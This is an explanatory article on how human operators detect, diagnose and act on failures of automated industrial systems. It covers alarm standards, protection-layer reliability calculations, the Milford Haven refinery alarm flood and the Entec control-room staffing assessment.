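# Detect, diagnose, act: how human operators are made responsible for automated systems

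## The three stages and what it means to be responsible for them

"Detect, diagnose, act" describes the steps a person takes when an automated system is failing: noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is, and doing something about it. Engineers and regulators in several safety-critical industries use versions of this sequence to set time limits, staff control rooms and divide work between people and machines. The sequence is also relevant to who is held responsible for the outcome when an intervention comes too late.

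Suppose a control system is filling a storage tank at a chemical plant. It reads a level gauge and will close the inlet valve once the tank is 80 percent full. The gauge sticks at 70 percent, so the valve stays open and the level keeps rising. At 2:00 a.m., a separate switch set at 90 percent triggers an alarm in the control room. The tank will overflow at 2:20 a.m.

The operator is busy with another unit and takes a minute to register the alarm, so detection ends at 2:01. The gauge shows 70 percent while the alarm indicates 90, so one of them must be wrong. The operator checks the inflow meter, which shows liquid still entering, and then the gauge's trend line, which has been flat for forty minutes. By 2:07 the operator has concluded that the gauge is stuck and that someone has to close the inlet by hand. Diagnosis ends there, even though nobody yet knows why the gauge stuck. Action begins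 with a radio call to a colleague in the field and ends at 2:12, when the colleague shuts the valve with the tank 96 percent full.

### One sequence under several names

No single document founded this framework. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people notice failures, describes an early version that Curry and Gai published in 1976. Its stages were failure detection, failure identification and corrective action. Later versions developed within particular industries. The international alarm standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has clauses headed "Detect", "Diagnose" and "Respond". In Britain, *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) set out a method for judging whether a control room has enough staff, based on the tasks of detecting incidents, diagnosing them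 and recovering to a safe state. A later user guide to that method, the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements*, shortens this to "detect, diagnose and recover".

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, produced a tool for analysing how people recover from automation failures in air traffic control, and lists detection, diagnosis and correction among its key terms. The psychologists McBride, Rogers and Fisk reviewed research on automation in general and used "error management" to mean the whole process of detecting, understanding and correcting an automated system's errors.

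| Source | Setting | Noticing | Working it out | Doing something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and Gai, in Gawron | System failures, mainly in aviation | Failure detection | Failure identification | Corrective action |
| IEC | Process plant alarms | Detect | Diagnose | Respond |
| Brabazon and Conlin | Control room staffing | Detect | Diagnose | Recover to a safe state |
| EUROCONTROL | Air traffic control | Detection | Diagnosis | Correction |
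| McBride and colleagues | Automation in general | Detecting | Understanding | Correcting |

The wording makes a practical difference in the last column. At 2:12 the tank operator has responded, but it is arguable whether the operator has recovered the plant to a safe state, because the tank is nearly full and its controller still depends on a broken gauge. A time limit that allows for a response may be too short for a recovery.

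Sources differ on where diagnosis ends and action begins. Todd Stauffer, Nicholas Sands and David Strobhar, three engineers writing in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), include the choice of a remedy in diagnosis, whereas the four-stage model that researchers use to classify automation treats decisions as a separate stage. Stauffer and colleagues report that most failures come from detection and diagnosis, and that operators much less often know what to do but turn the wrong valve. This result is partly due to how they classify failures, because they count an operator who misreads the fault and then carries out the wrong remedy perfectly as having failed at diagnosis.

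### Supervisory control

All these versions assume a job like the one in the example, where a computer controls the tank's level and the operator watches the computer. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The idea goes back to a 1967 paper by Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it rests on an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

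People who work from summaries miss things. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and that activity at one level tends to be hidden from the others. This is efficient in normal conditions, but in abnormal ones it makes the state of the system very hard to establish, which slows diagnosis.

Their account divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. Detection is part of monitoring, and action is part of intervening. Diagnosis has no step of its own, although the tank operator spent half of the twelve minutes on it. The omission hardly matters in the simplest cases. An elevator operator who presses "door open" for an approaching passenger is supervising an automatic door and has almost nothing to diagnose. The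 omission matters more in a nuclear plant, where extreme abnormalities trigger the main safeguards automatically, but people must take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

People were kept in such systems because, as Sheridan and Hennessy report, they were believed at the time to cope far better than computers with unusual circumstances. This was partly because engineers could not write down the equations and criteria a computer would need to handle those circumstances.

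### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, attacked the practice of leaving people with whatever engineers could not specify. Her short paper remains the standard statement of the problem. A designer may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The tasks left over are an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support for them. In practice, the operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

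Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may have lost this skill. Unpractised operators also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary control because the process is already going wrong.

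Diagnosis requires knowledge of the process, and automation also takes away the chance to acquire it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall that knowledge less readily if they seldom use it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to find this out. The tank operator has no such preparation, and has twenty minutes between the alarm and the overflow.

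Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments, which Bainbridge traced to Mackworth in 1950, found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants can hand the watching to an alarm system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also mask a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. The hardest case, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task", is monitoring a computer that decides faster, and on more information, than any person could. Nobody can check its decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. The grounds for that judgement are weak if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

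She concluded that automating a process paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling it could perform. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. Neither is a complete answer, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

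The experiments on detection are more mixed than the argument's standing suggests. Gawron reviews a series by Kessel and Wickens in which people noticed failures faster and more accurately when they controlled a system by hand than when they watched it run. In work by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines manually and under 40 percent when automation did it. But when Ephrath and Curry tested fifteen professional pilots in a landing simulator, the pilots missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand. To reconcile such conflicting findings, Rouse proposed in 1981 that manual control helps when it supplies useful cues and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them. That seems right, and it limits one part of Bainbridge's case but does not affect the points about lost skill and knowledge.

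Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, places Bainbridge's paper after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for human operators to be removed as a source of error. Bainbridge explained why removing them would make matters worse. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, judged the problems still unresolved more than three decades later. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* summarises what human factors researchers now also call the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

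### The time condition

Even a skilled and attentive operator needs time for each stage. An intervention can succeed only if

*detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time available*

where the time available runs from the first sign of the failure to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. In the tank example the sum is 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 minutes against 20 available, so the condition holds with eight minutes to spare.

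The first sign arguably came earlier, at 1:20, when the gauge's trend line went flat. Starting the clock there raises the time available to 60 minutes, the detection time to 41, and the total for all three stages to 52, so the margin is still eight minutes. But detection now takes up nearly four fifths of that total, which makes a display that flags a frozen gauge look like a better investment than a quicker field crew.

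The condition can fail when an autopilot stops working during a landing. Gawron reports a 1968 simulator study in which Vreuls and colleagues introduced autopilot failures during final approach. When the autopilot went dead without a caution light, pilots took an average of 15.68 seconds to notice. If pilots had 15 seconds to save the landing, the average pilot would run out of time before starting to diagnose the failure. When the autopilot drifted slowly instead, pilots noticed in 7.15 seconds, which would leave just under eight seconds to diagnose the failure and act. Some pilots then misidentified the failed axis or disengaged the wrong one, and such mistakes also take time.

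Averages can make operators look more reliable than they are. Pilots in the same study never noticed 39 of the 216 dead-autopilot failures, or 18 percent, so even unlimited time for diagnosis and action could not have raised their success rate above 82 percent. Response times can also vary widely among those who do respond. In a later simulator study by Beringer, pilots took between 21.2 and 85.1 seconds to respond to a slow drift in pitch, so 60 seconds would be enough for some of them but not others. The condition is therefore better treated as a probability than as a yes or no, and a designer who wants intervention to work nearly every time has to plan for the slow responders. That is difficult because nobody can calculate human performance in advance, only estimate it, as the automation industry body ISA (2016) points out.

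Bainbridge drew design rules from the same consideration. If a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. If it fails within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, whatever that costs. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In intermediate cases, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. They then act before they diagnose the failure, which works only if their training has covered every category of failure.

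### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the plant's managers assign the night operator to answer the high-level alarm. The operator now has one kind of responsibility for it, role responsibility, which means the duties that come with an assigned job. Causal responsibility is how much a person's contribution determined the outcome. One way to gauge it is to ask how different the outcome would have been if that person had acted otherwise. Legal responsibility is liability to pay damages or be punished.

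A person can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. If the inlet valve has rusted and takes 25 minutes to close, the operator's role is unchanged, but their causal responsibility for the overflow is close to nil, because the tank overflows whatever they do. Legal responsibility depends on the rules that apply, and a court could hold the operator, the company or whoever neglected the valve liable.

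Managers can assign a role in a job description, but that doesn't give the operator causal influence. For the operator to make a difference, the time condition has to hold, the displays have to show what is wrong, and the operator must have the skill and the means to intervene. Much of this depends on other people, such as the designer of the alarms or the manager who sets the training budget. Dividing up the stages can reduce the operator's influence further. If a computer detects the fault, diagnoses it and tells the operator which button to press, the operator has the role of acting, but the computer's instruction largely determines the result. Bainbridge saw little point in that arrangement, since the computer could just as well activate a device more reliable than a person.

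British safety guidance has a formal example of this gap. The Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, written for its inspectors of hazardous sites, states that an alarm a company relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident should include a response by an operator, which makes the operator's role part of the safety function. But the guidance does not cover how reliable a company should assume the operator to be, because such assessments need experts and are prone to error. That limit is defensible in a guidance document, but it means a company can document the role in full and still not know how often the operator would prevent the accident.

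Experimental evidence suggests that human monitors can do poorly at correcting an algorithm's worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervised an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance and could adjust them. They adjusted 64 percent of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60 percent of those with the largest. When they stepped in, they made smaller corrections to the large errors than to the small ones. The difference in frequency is slight, and judging such estimates is very different from running a plant, but a monitor meant to catch the worst mistakes should correct large errors more often and by more.

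After an accident, it is easy to assign causal responsibility to the operator just because the operator had the job of responding and did not. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, objects that people design systems in which human error is inevitable and then blame the human. Stauffer and colleagues similarly argue in *Chemical Engineering Progress* that "operator error" is often the wrong label for a failure in alarm design. But they also say that good alarm management cannot make up for an operator who wrongly assumes that an alarm is not real. In their example of misplaced blame, an operator ignores an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason, and the company may respond with discipline, more training or a longer procedure without fixing the alarm.

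## Alarm response in process plants

Companies that run chemical plants, refineries and oil platforms often count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer, one of several independent safeguards between a fault and an accident. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) gives the usual order of these layers. The process control system comes first, then the alarm and the operator, then an automatic shutdown system, or trip. Further layers limit the damage if all three fail. A company that counts the operator's response as a layer can often use a less reliable trip, so it has a financial reason to claim that its operators will respond.

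### The alarm response timeline

The IEC adapted its alarm standard, IEC 62682, from the American standard ISA-18.2 and updated it in 2022 to reflect changes in the American text. IEC 62682 contains models of the alarm and the operator.

The model of the alarm is a timeline. In the tank example, the level is normal until 2:00, when it crosses the alarm setpoint of 90 percent and the alarm becomes "unacknowledged". At 2:01 the operator presses a key to silence the horn, the alarm becomes "acknowledged", and the response begins. After the colleague has shut the valve and drained off the excess, the alarm returns to normal. It usually clears slightly below the setpoint, at perhaps 88 percent, so that ripples around 90 do not set it off repeatedly. Engineers call this gap the deadband. If nobody intervenes successfully, the level reaches the consequence threshold, here 100 percent.

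The operator's deadline for acting comes before the process reaches the threshold, because a correction takes time to work. The allowable response time is the time from the alarm to that deadline. If the inlet valve took three minutes to close, the colleague would have to start closing it by 2:17, so the allowable response time would be 17 minutes.

In the model of the operator, detect, diagnose and respond form a feedback loop. After the response, the displays show whether it worked, and if it did not, the operator repeats the loop. Conditions that make people better or worse at a task, called performance shaping factors, can affect every stage. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, mentions fatigue, poor training, rising workload and too many alarms.

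Both models are in a part of the standard that contains no mandatory requirements. Those come later and cover matters such as documentation, training and testing. The recommended performance measures are mostly counts, such as alarms per operator or alarms that stay on too long. A plant could collect them and still not know how long its operators take to diagnose a fault.

The control system can log an operator's acknowledgement of an alarm, but this shows only that somebody pressed a key, not that the operator noticed the problem. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*, reports that operators with no time to read their messages press "acknowledge all" or put a sock in the horn. The log from such a control room would make it look as if the operator had noticed everything.

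### Why an alarm must require a response

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former inspector for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines an alarm as an indication of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response by a person. If nobody can say what the response is, the signal should not be an alarm. For example, a message that a pump has started as planned belongs in a log. An alarm works as a protection layer only if someone acts on it, because detecting and diagnosing a high level in a tank does not lower it. An alarm without a response therefore adds nothing to safety, and it takes attention away from alarms that need one.

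HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have enough time to carry out the response. Many plants have not even defined the response. Foord cites researchers who visited industrial sites in the 1990s and very rarely found one with a written response to every alarm.

A written response can also be the wrong one. Foord reports that during the first Channel Tunnel fire, the staff's defined response began with checking that the alarm was not false. This contributed to a significant delay before anyone told the train driver, and the investigators recommended removing the step. Bridges (2017), a safety consultant, takes nearly the opposite view in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*. Bridges regards the ability to recognise false alarms as a strength of human operators, because it prevents needless shutdowns, and includes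 a step for it in troubleshooting guides. The right choice depends on the time available. The tank operator has a few minutes to compare the gauge with the inflow meter, but the driver of a burning train needs to know at once.

### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers measure a protection layer's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. An operator with a figure of 0.1 fails to respond correctly one time in ten. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical assumption for a well-designed system. It accepts that 0.01 may be achievable at best, if a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them. These are planning figures for operators in general, not measurements of the people in a particular control room.

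The operator is only part of the layer. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Alarm Management* (2024) counts the equipment that delivers the alarm, the equipment needed for the response and the operator's own activity as parts of the safety system. Suppose the tank's level switch fails one time in a hundred and its inlet valve two times in a hundred. With an operator at 0.1, the probability that the whole function fails is

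*1 − (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.127*

The difference matters because HSE divides safety alarms into two classes at a failure probability of 0.1. A "low integrity safety instrumented alarm function" has a probability of 0.1 or more, so it reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. A "safety instrumented alarm function" has a lower probability, and HSE treats it as a safety instrumented system under BS EN 61511, the standard that also applies to automatic trips. The dividing line reflects the scope of that standard. HSE notes in separate guidance that the standard sets a minimum level of performance and mostly does not apply below it.

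An alarm that relies on a typical operator therefore falls in the lower class even if the equipment never fails. To claim the higher class, a company has to show that its operators are better than typical.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Layer-of-protection analysis combines these figures by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks once every ten years, and the company has also installed a trip with its own sensor and valve. The trip cuts off the inflow at 98 percent and fails one time in a hundred. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out failures of the alarm equipment.

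| | Gauge sticks, per year | Operator fails | Trip fails | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has enough time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 (one in 10,000 years) |
| Operator has too little time | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) |

If the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, the design meets that target only if the calculation includes the operator's response to the alarm. Otherwise the company needs a trip that is ten times as reliable. exida points out that a more reliable trip is more complicated and expensive, and needs more frequent testing. Keeping the operator and leaving out the trip would result in one overflow a century.

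exida's own example begins with a loss of cooling water once every two years. The analyst multiplies this by factors for the process design, the operator, a relief valve and the chance of ignition, and arrives at 0.000021 fires a year, or about one in 48,000 years. The operator's factor is 0.2. Setting it to 1 would make a fire five times as likely, at about one in 9,500 years.

### Conditions for counting the operator

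The figure of 0.1 applies only if the company can meet several conditions. exida, Bridges and HSE word them differently, but together they require the following:

- The alarm and the response share no equipment with the original fault or with another layer. Bridges extends this to people. If an operator's mistake caused the problem, the company cannot count on the same operator to correct it, because the fatigue or distraction behind the mistake may still be there.
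- Somebody is always monitoring the process, with relief for breaks.
- There is enough time to detect the problem, diagnose it and respond.
- Each alarm has a written response. HSE, citing the British industry guide EEMUA 191, wants this to be simple, obvious and always the same.
- Operators have trained in the response and practised it. Bridges wants it to be second nature, since they often will not have time to look up a procedure.
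- The company tests whether operators succeed in time, and audits the tests.

Safeguards that are independent on a diagram can fail together in practice. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, which exploded in 2005, staff knew that a tank's level gauge was faulty, and the high-level alarm relied on that gauge. The tank also had a separate high-level trip, but according to Foord nobody on site realised that the new design would slip into its test position unless someone locked it. Neither the alarm nor the trip worked, and the tank overflowed. An analyst would have treated the two failures as independent, although poor maintenance and supervision contributed to both. The operators never received the alarm, so their skill at responding made no difference.

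### How much time is enough

The usual measure of the time available is process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by dividing the remaining margin by the speed at which the process is using it up:

*process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − alarm setpoint) ÷ rate of change*

The tank's level rises by half a percentage point a minute, so an alarm at 90 percent gives the operator (100 − 90) ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes before the tank is full. BS EN 61511 counts from the fault, but an operator who has no sign of trouble cannot use the time before the alarm, so counting from the alarm is a better way to judge a human response.

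A designer can sometimes give the operator more time by moving the alarm setpoint. An alarm at 85 percent would give the tank operator 30 minutes, but it would also cause more false alarms, because the controller normally fills the tank to 80 percent. Fast processes leave less room for this. Akintoye and Harrow simulated a distillation column in a chemical plant. When a valve at the top closed, the pressure rose from 0.6 bar towards the design limit of 5.3 bar. The alarm was set at 0.9 bar, so it sounded after 6 percent of the possible rise, and a lower setpoint would have added little time. In this scenario and two others, the time available to respond was well below the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes they took from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191. They concluded that the alarms could not count as protection layers.

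There is no agreed minimum. Foord notes that the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 does not set one, and that companies choose their own. The tank alarm would pass some tests and fail others:

| Source of the rule | Minimum time | Tank alarm, with 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One company, cited by exida | 10 minutes | Passes |
| EEMUA 191 (2007), cited by Akintoye and Harrow | 20 to 30 minutes | Borderline |
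| exida's table of operator reliability | More than 20 minutes | Just fails |
| Bridges, for work out in the plant | More than 10 minutes to respond, using at most half the process safety time | Just fails |

Exida's scheme assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to an operator who meets every condition and 1 to an operator who misses any of them. The jump is artificial, since an operator does not become ten times more likely to fail when the time available drops from 21 minutes to 19. The rule is still sensible for a company that has not measured how its operators perform under time pressure, because when it is wrong, the company will usually end up with a better trip than it needs.

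Bridges also applies the time condition, with a separate figure for each stage. Estimates of decision time varied too much between assessors, so the method sets it at five minutes for a simple process and ten for a complex one, provided that operators have a troubleshooting guide. A company can count operators as a protection layer only for faults that its engineers foresaw, not for those that require novel diagnosis. This is a large exclusion, because designers kept people in control rooms partly to deal with unusual circumstances, as Sheridan and Hennessy reported.

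### Testing the figure

Some companies assume that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim a 0.1 probability of failure for an operator's response to an alarm. Bridges disagrees and prefers drills in which operators show that they can respond in time. In Bridges's example, a unit has 20 operators and 130 alarms that count as protection layers, so having every operator practise every alarm once a year would take 2,600 drills. Bridges proposes testing a sample to reduce the burden.

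Even a full drill programme produces limited evidence. A company needs 29 successful drills in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below 0.1, the typical figure, because an operator who failed one time in ten would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a run. For 0.01, the best figure, the company needs 299. If 20 operators each practise an alarm once a year, 29 drills take two years and 299 take fifteen. The calculation also assumes that the operators are equally good and that a drill is as hard as a real emergency. exida allows 0.01 for thoroughly drilled responses but says that process plants rarely achieve it.

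The alternative is to estimate the figure from working conditions, using multipliers that Bridges adapted largely from a method for nuclear plants. The worked example starts with an error probability of 0.0008 for a task performed many times a day. Slight fatigue doubles it, the lack of a standard for verbal communication triples it, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by about 16.5. The result is 0.079, which Bridges rounds up to 0.1. With 60-hour weeks, the fatigue multiplier would be five instead of two and the result about 0.2, too high for the operators' response to count as a protection layer. The exact numbers are debatable, but the example shows how a decision about shifts alone could remove a protection layer.

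### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted processes at Texaco and Gulf's jointly owned refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Over the following hours, a vessel designed to separate liquid from gas overfilled with liquid, and the refinery exploded. Repairs cost about £48 million, and a court fined the owners £200,000 plus costs.

Human Factors 101 reports the investigation's findings that alarms arrived at an estimated rate of one every two to three seconds for several hours after the lightning strike, and that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 of them in the last 11 minutes. At ten seconds per alarm, the operators would have needed about 23 minutes just to read them all, even if they split them equally. EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than ten alarms per operator in the ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven, each operator's share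 was about 125 per ten minutes.

Alarm priorities did little to help the operators pick out the alarms that mattered, because most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms appeared as high priority, including many that were only informative. The display also did not distinguish the safety-critical alarms. Several operators did not notice the liquid building up.

The flood of alarms also left the operators little chance of diagnosing the problem, and the displays made diagnosis harder. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the graphics gave no adequate overview of the process. An operator who trusted the display would have looked for the cause elsewhere. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

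The operators had enough time overall, because the alarms had been arriving for about five hours, but they had too little time for each alarm. A minimum response time would not have revealed this problem, because the analyst applies it to one alarm at a time and assumes the operator is free to deal with it.

A flood also undermines the multiplication in a layer-of-protection analysis. The calculation assumes that whatever caused the fault did not make the operator less reliable, but at Milford Haven the same upset caused the fault and made the operators less reliable. Suppose an operator fails one time in ten in normal conditions and every time during a flood, and that a tenth of emergencies occur during floods. The average failure probability is then (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.19, nearly double the typical figure of 0.1. The share of emergencies that occur during floods may well be higher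 than a tenth because, as exida acknowledges, safety-critical alarms are most likely to occur during major upsets. Drills in a quiet control room would not show how much more often operators fail during a flood.

After the explosion, HSE recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms distinguishable and limit alarms to a number that operators can monitor. It also recommended that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm". A company can follow that advice and still count the operator as one layer of protection, as long as the plant would be acceptably safe without the operator. The tank with an operator and no trip would not meet that condition.

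Other plants have also had alarm floods. At Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which had a major accident in 1998, investigators of an earlier incident counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Foord describes a North Sea oil platform with 189 emergency alarms shared between two operators, against a benchmark of about 20 each. Plants can reduce the load by suppressing alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, or by letting operators "shelve" minor ones for half an hour. exida cites a study in which short time delays and other configuration changes cut alarm rates by 45 to 90 percent. Even a 90 percent cut at Milford Haven would have left each operator slightly above the recommended limit. Suppression can also hide an alarm after it becomes relevant again, so HSE asks for controls to make sure that such alarms come back.

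### A written standard for human performance

*The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) summarises the objections of Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors to the way companies treat people as barriers, the institute's term for protection layers that meet strict criteria. The institute objects that companies often have unrealistic expectations of what people will do in the conditions that exist when a barrier has to work. Managers tend to picture a task as it looks from an office, without the compromises people make under real pressure. The institute also objects that companies usually write a performance specification for equipment but rarely, if ever, for the person who has to use it.

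The institute's remedy is a human performance standard for each barrier that depends on a person. Each standard states who is involved, what competence they need, how fast they must act and what counts as success. It also describes what makes the response specific to the threat and any expectations about the surrounding work that are critical to the barrier.

McLeod and Randle give the example of an overload alarm on a crane. The crane driver detects, decides and acts, while communicating with a supervisor or signaller. The driver must understand the alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. Deciding to stop should require no judgement, although the driver will need judgement to work out how to lower the load safely. The driver must also be able to tell before a lift if the alarm is not working, and must not start the lift in that case.

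Bridges wants more than five minutes for a response from a control room, so three seconds looks like exactly the kind of expectation the institute complains about. The difference is partly justified, because the driver is already operating the crane by hand and has nothing to diagnose before stopping it. But specifying "one second" does not make drivers that fast. A company would still have to test them, and the standard provides a pass mark for that test.

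The white paper does not recommend a method for calculating human reliability, and McLeod and Randle think that trying to calculate it can be futile. They describe an alarm in a doctors' record system that could be defeated by so many organisational factors that no estimate of its reliability would be objective. They prefer to identify the barriers a company depends on and the ways each could fail. That is useful advice for a medical practice, but a chemical company still needs a number to decide how reliable an automatic trip to buy, and drills against a written standard provide a better one than a generic failure probability of 0.1.

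The institute also wants every barrier to have an owner with enough authority to maintain it. The owner will rarely be the person who performs it. If the company will not commit the resources, it has to stop calling the measure a barrier. At the tank, the night operator would be responsible for answering the alarm, and a named manager for the switch, the drills and having enough people on shift to respond.

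## The British staffing assessment for control rooms

Counting an operator's response as a protection layer assumes that somebody is on shift and free to respond. When HSE noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams, it commissioned the consultancy Entec to develop a test of that assumption. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) describe the test, which is usually called the Entec method.

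Brabazon and Conlin had little accident evidence. Investigators rarely blamed an accident on too few staff, although they often mentioned heavy workloads during upsets. Brabazon and Conlin suspected that investigators took team size as given and blamed missed alarms or slow responses instead. Experiments in nuclear simulators gave clearer evidence that a team can become too small to keep control of the plant.

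In this method, the company describes its current or planned staffing arrangements, and a team that includes control room operators checks whether these would work in specific accidents. The method does not calculate how many people a site needs. A site that fails may be able to redistribute tasks, change its procedures or buy better equipment instead of hiring more people.

### Eight decision trees

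The team first defines a scenario in detail, including the leak, the wind direction and where each person is when it starts. It then works through eight trees of mostly yes/no questions. Brabazon and Conlin describe the first three as tests of detection and the other five as tests of diagnosis and recovery. Trees 4 and 5 cover diagnosis, and trees 6 to 8 deal only with recovery.

| Tree | Opening question | Stage | A site fails if, for example |
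|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the control room always staffed? | Detection | The operator is out and no dependable alarm would reach them |
| 2 | Does the operator have tasks away from the console? | Detection | The same happens while the operator is away from the console |
| 3 | What else does the operator do besides monitoring? | Detection | A distracted operator misses an alarm and the plant trips to an unsafe state |
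| 4 | Does the operator need more information? | Diagnosis | The information is wrong or out of reach, and no alternative works in time |
| 5 | Does the operator need to call for help? | Diagnosis | The helper is held up and nobody else can help in time |
| 6 | Who carries out the recovery? | Recovery | The work takes longer than the time available |
| 7 | Does the operator need to communicate with the field? | Recovery | The radio can fail and has no dependable backup |
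| 8 | What else must the operator do during the recovery? | Recovery | Phone calls and other duties leave too little time |

Most of these questions apply the time condition. In tree 1, the team compares the longest time the operator spends outside the control room with the shortest time in which an accident could become unrecoverable, meaning that no intervention can prevent the harm. The team also considers what would happen if the operator fell over outside or stopped to deal with a process problem. If the site relies on a pager to reach the operator, and the pager can fail, the site must have a backup, and it does not pass if the backup can fail too.

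No site could meet this rule if it were taken literally, because any equipment can break. Brabazon and Conlin accept evidence that the company has made failure as unlikely as is reasonably practicable, for example through regular testing and a backup that would not fail for the same reason as the main system. For human tasks, the team has to decide what failure rate it can tolerate before it judges whether the operators are reliable enough. Brabazon and Conlin warn against overconfidence, because failing only once in 1,000 attempts at a complex task would be exceptional. For alarm response, HSE typically assumes a failure rate of one in ten, which is a hundred times higher.

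### A gas leak that passes

The worked example is a gas leak on a weekday at a site with three operators on shift, at least one of them always in the control room. The time available is less than 30 minutes.

Tree 1 was settled because the control room was always staffed. In tree 2, the operator could leave the console for up to three minutes. An audible alarm would alert them, and if it failed, the plant would trip to a safe state. The site argued that the trip was dependable because it needed only two of three devices to agree and was tested monthly. Tree 3 was harder to pass because the operator also answered telephones, did paperwork and dealt with nuisance alarms. The site passed on the grounds that somebody was always within a minute of the console and that the alarm made "an annoying alarm sound".

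The scenario also passed tree 4. In tree 5, the operator would call for help by telephone, with radio, intercom and pager as independent backups. If one colleague was held up, the operator could call another, and both had to put calls from the control room first. For the recovery, the operator could reach people in the field over a public address system if the usual channel failed. Site security would alert a local emergency group, which would contact the emergency services if necessary. In tree 8, the assessors noted that the operator could face "too many" alarms to cope with, but still passed the scenario.

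The timing is the weakest part of the example. The site reasoned that it could diagnose the problem and recover because it had 30 minutes and could easily shut the plant down in less. But the scenario allowed less than 30 minutes, and the assessors did not add up the time needed for detection, diagnosis and action. The site passed all fifteen scenarios, but Brabazon and Conlin acknowledged that the scenarios were too vague for participants to picture what they would do.

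The Energy Institute addressed this problem in its 2004 user guide by recommending a timeline for each scenario. The timeline includes the time people need to reach the right place with the right tools, and the time they spend communicating, when they cannot do anything else. In the guide's example of a leak and fire, the fire service responds quickly but needs much longer to get into position. If the leak is likely to ignite within 54 minutes, the site will probably not recover in time. The gas site had less than 30 minutes, so if its fire service took as long, the operators would have to stop the leak themselves.

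### A lone operator who fails

The second case study was a plant that diluted a hazardous chemical in batches. One operator per shift watched the control room, worked on the plant and loaded tankers a few minutes up the road. In the scenario, a pipe joint leaks toxic gas at night and the wind carries it towards the road.

This scenario failed trees 1, 2 and 6. If the operator was injured or overcome outside, nobody else would hear the alarms. Even an operator who detected the leak would have had trouble stopping it, because the control room had no emergency stop and the isolation valves had to be operated by hand out on the plant.

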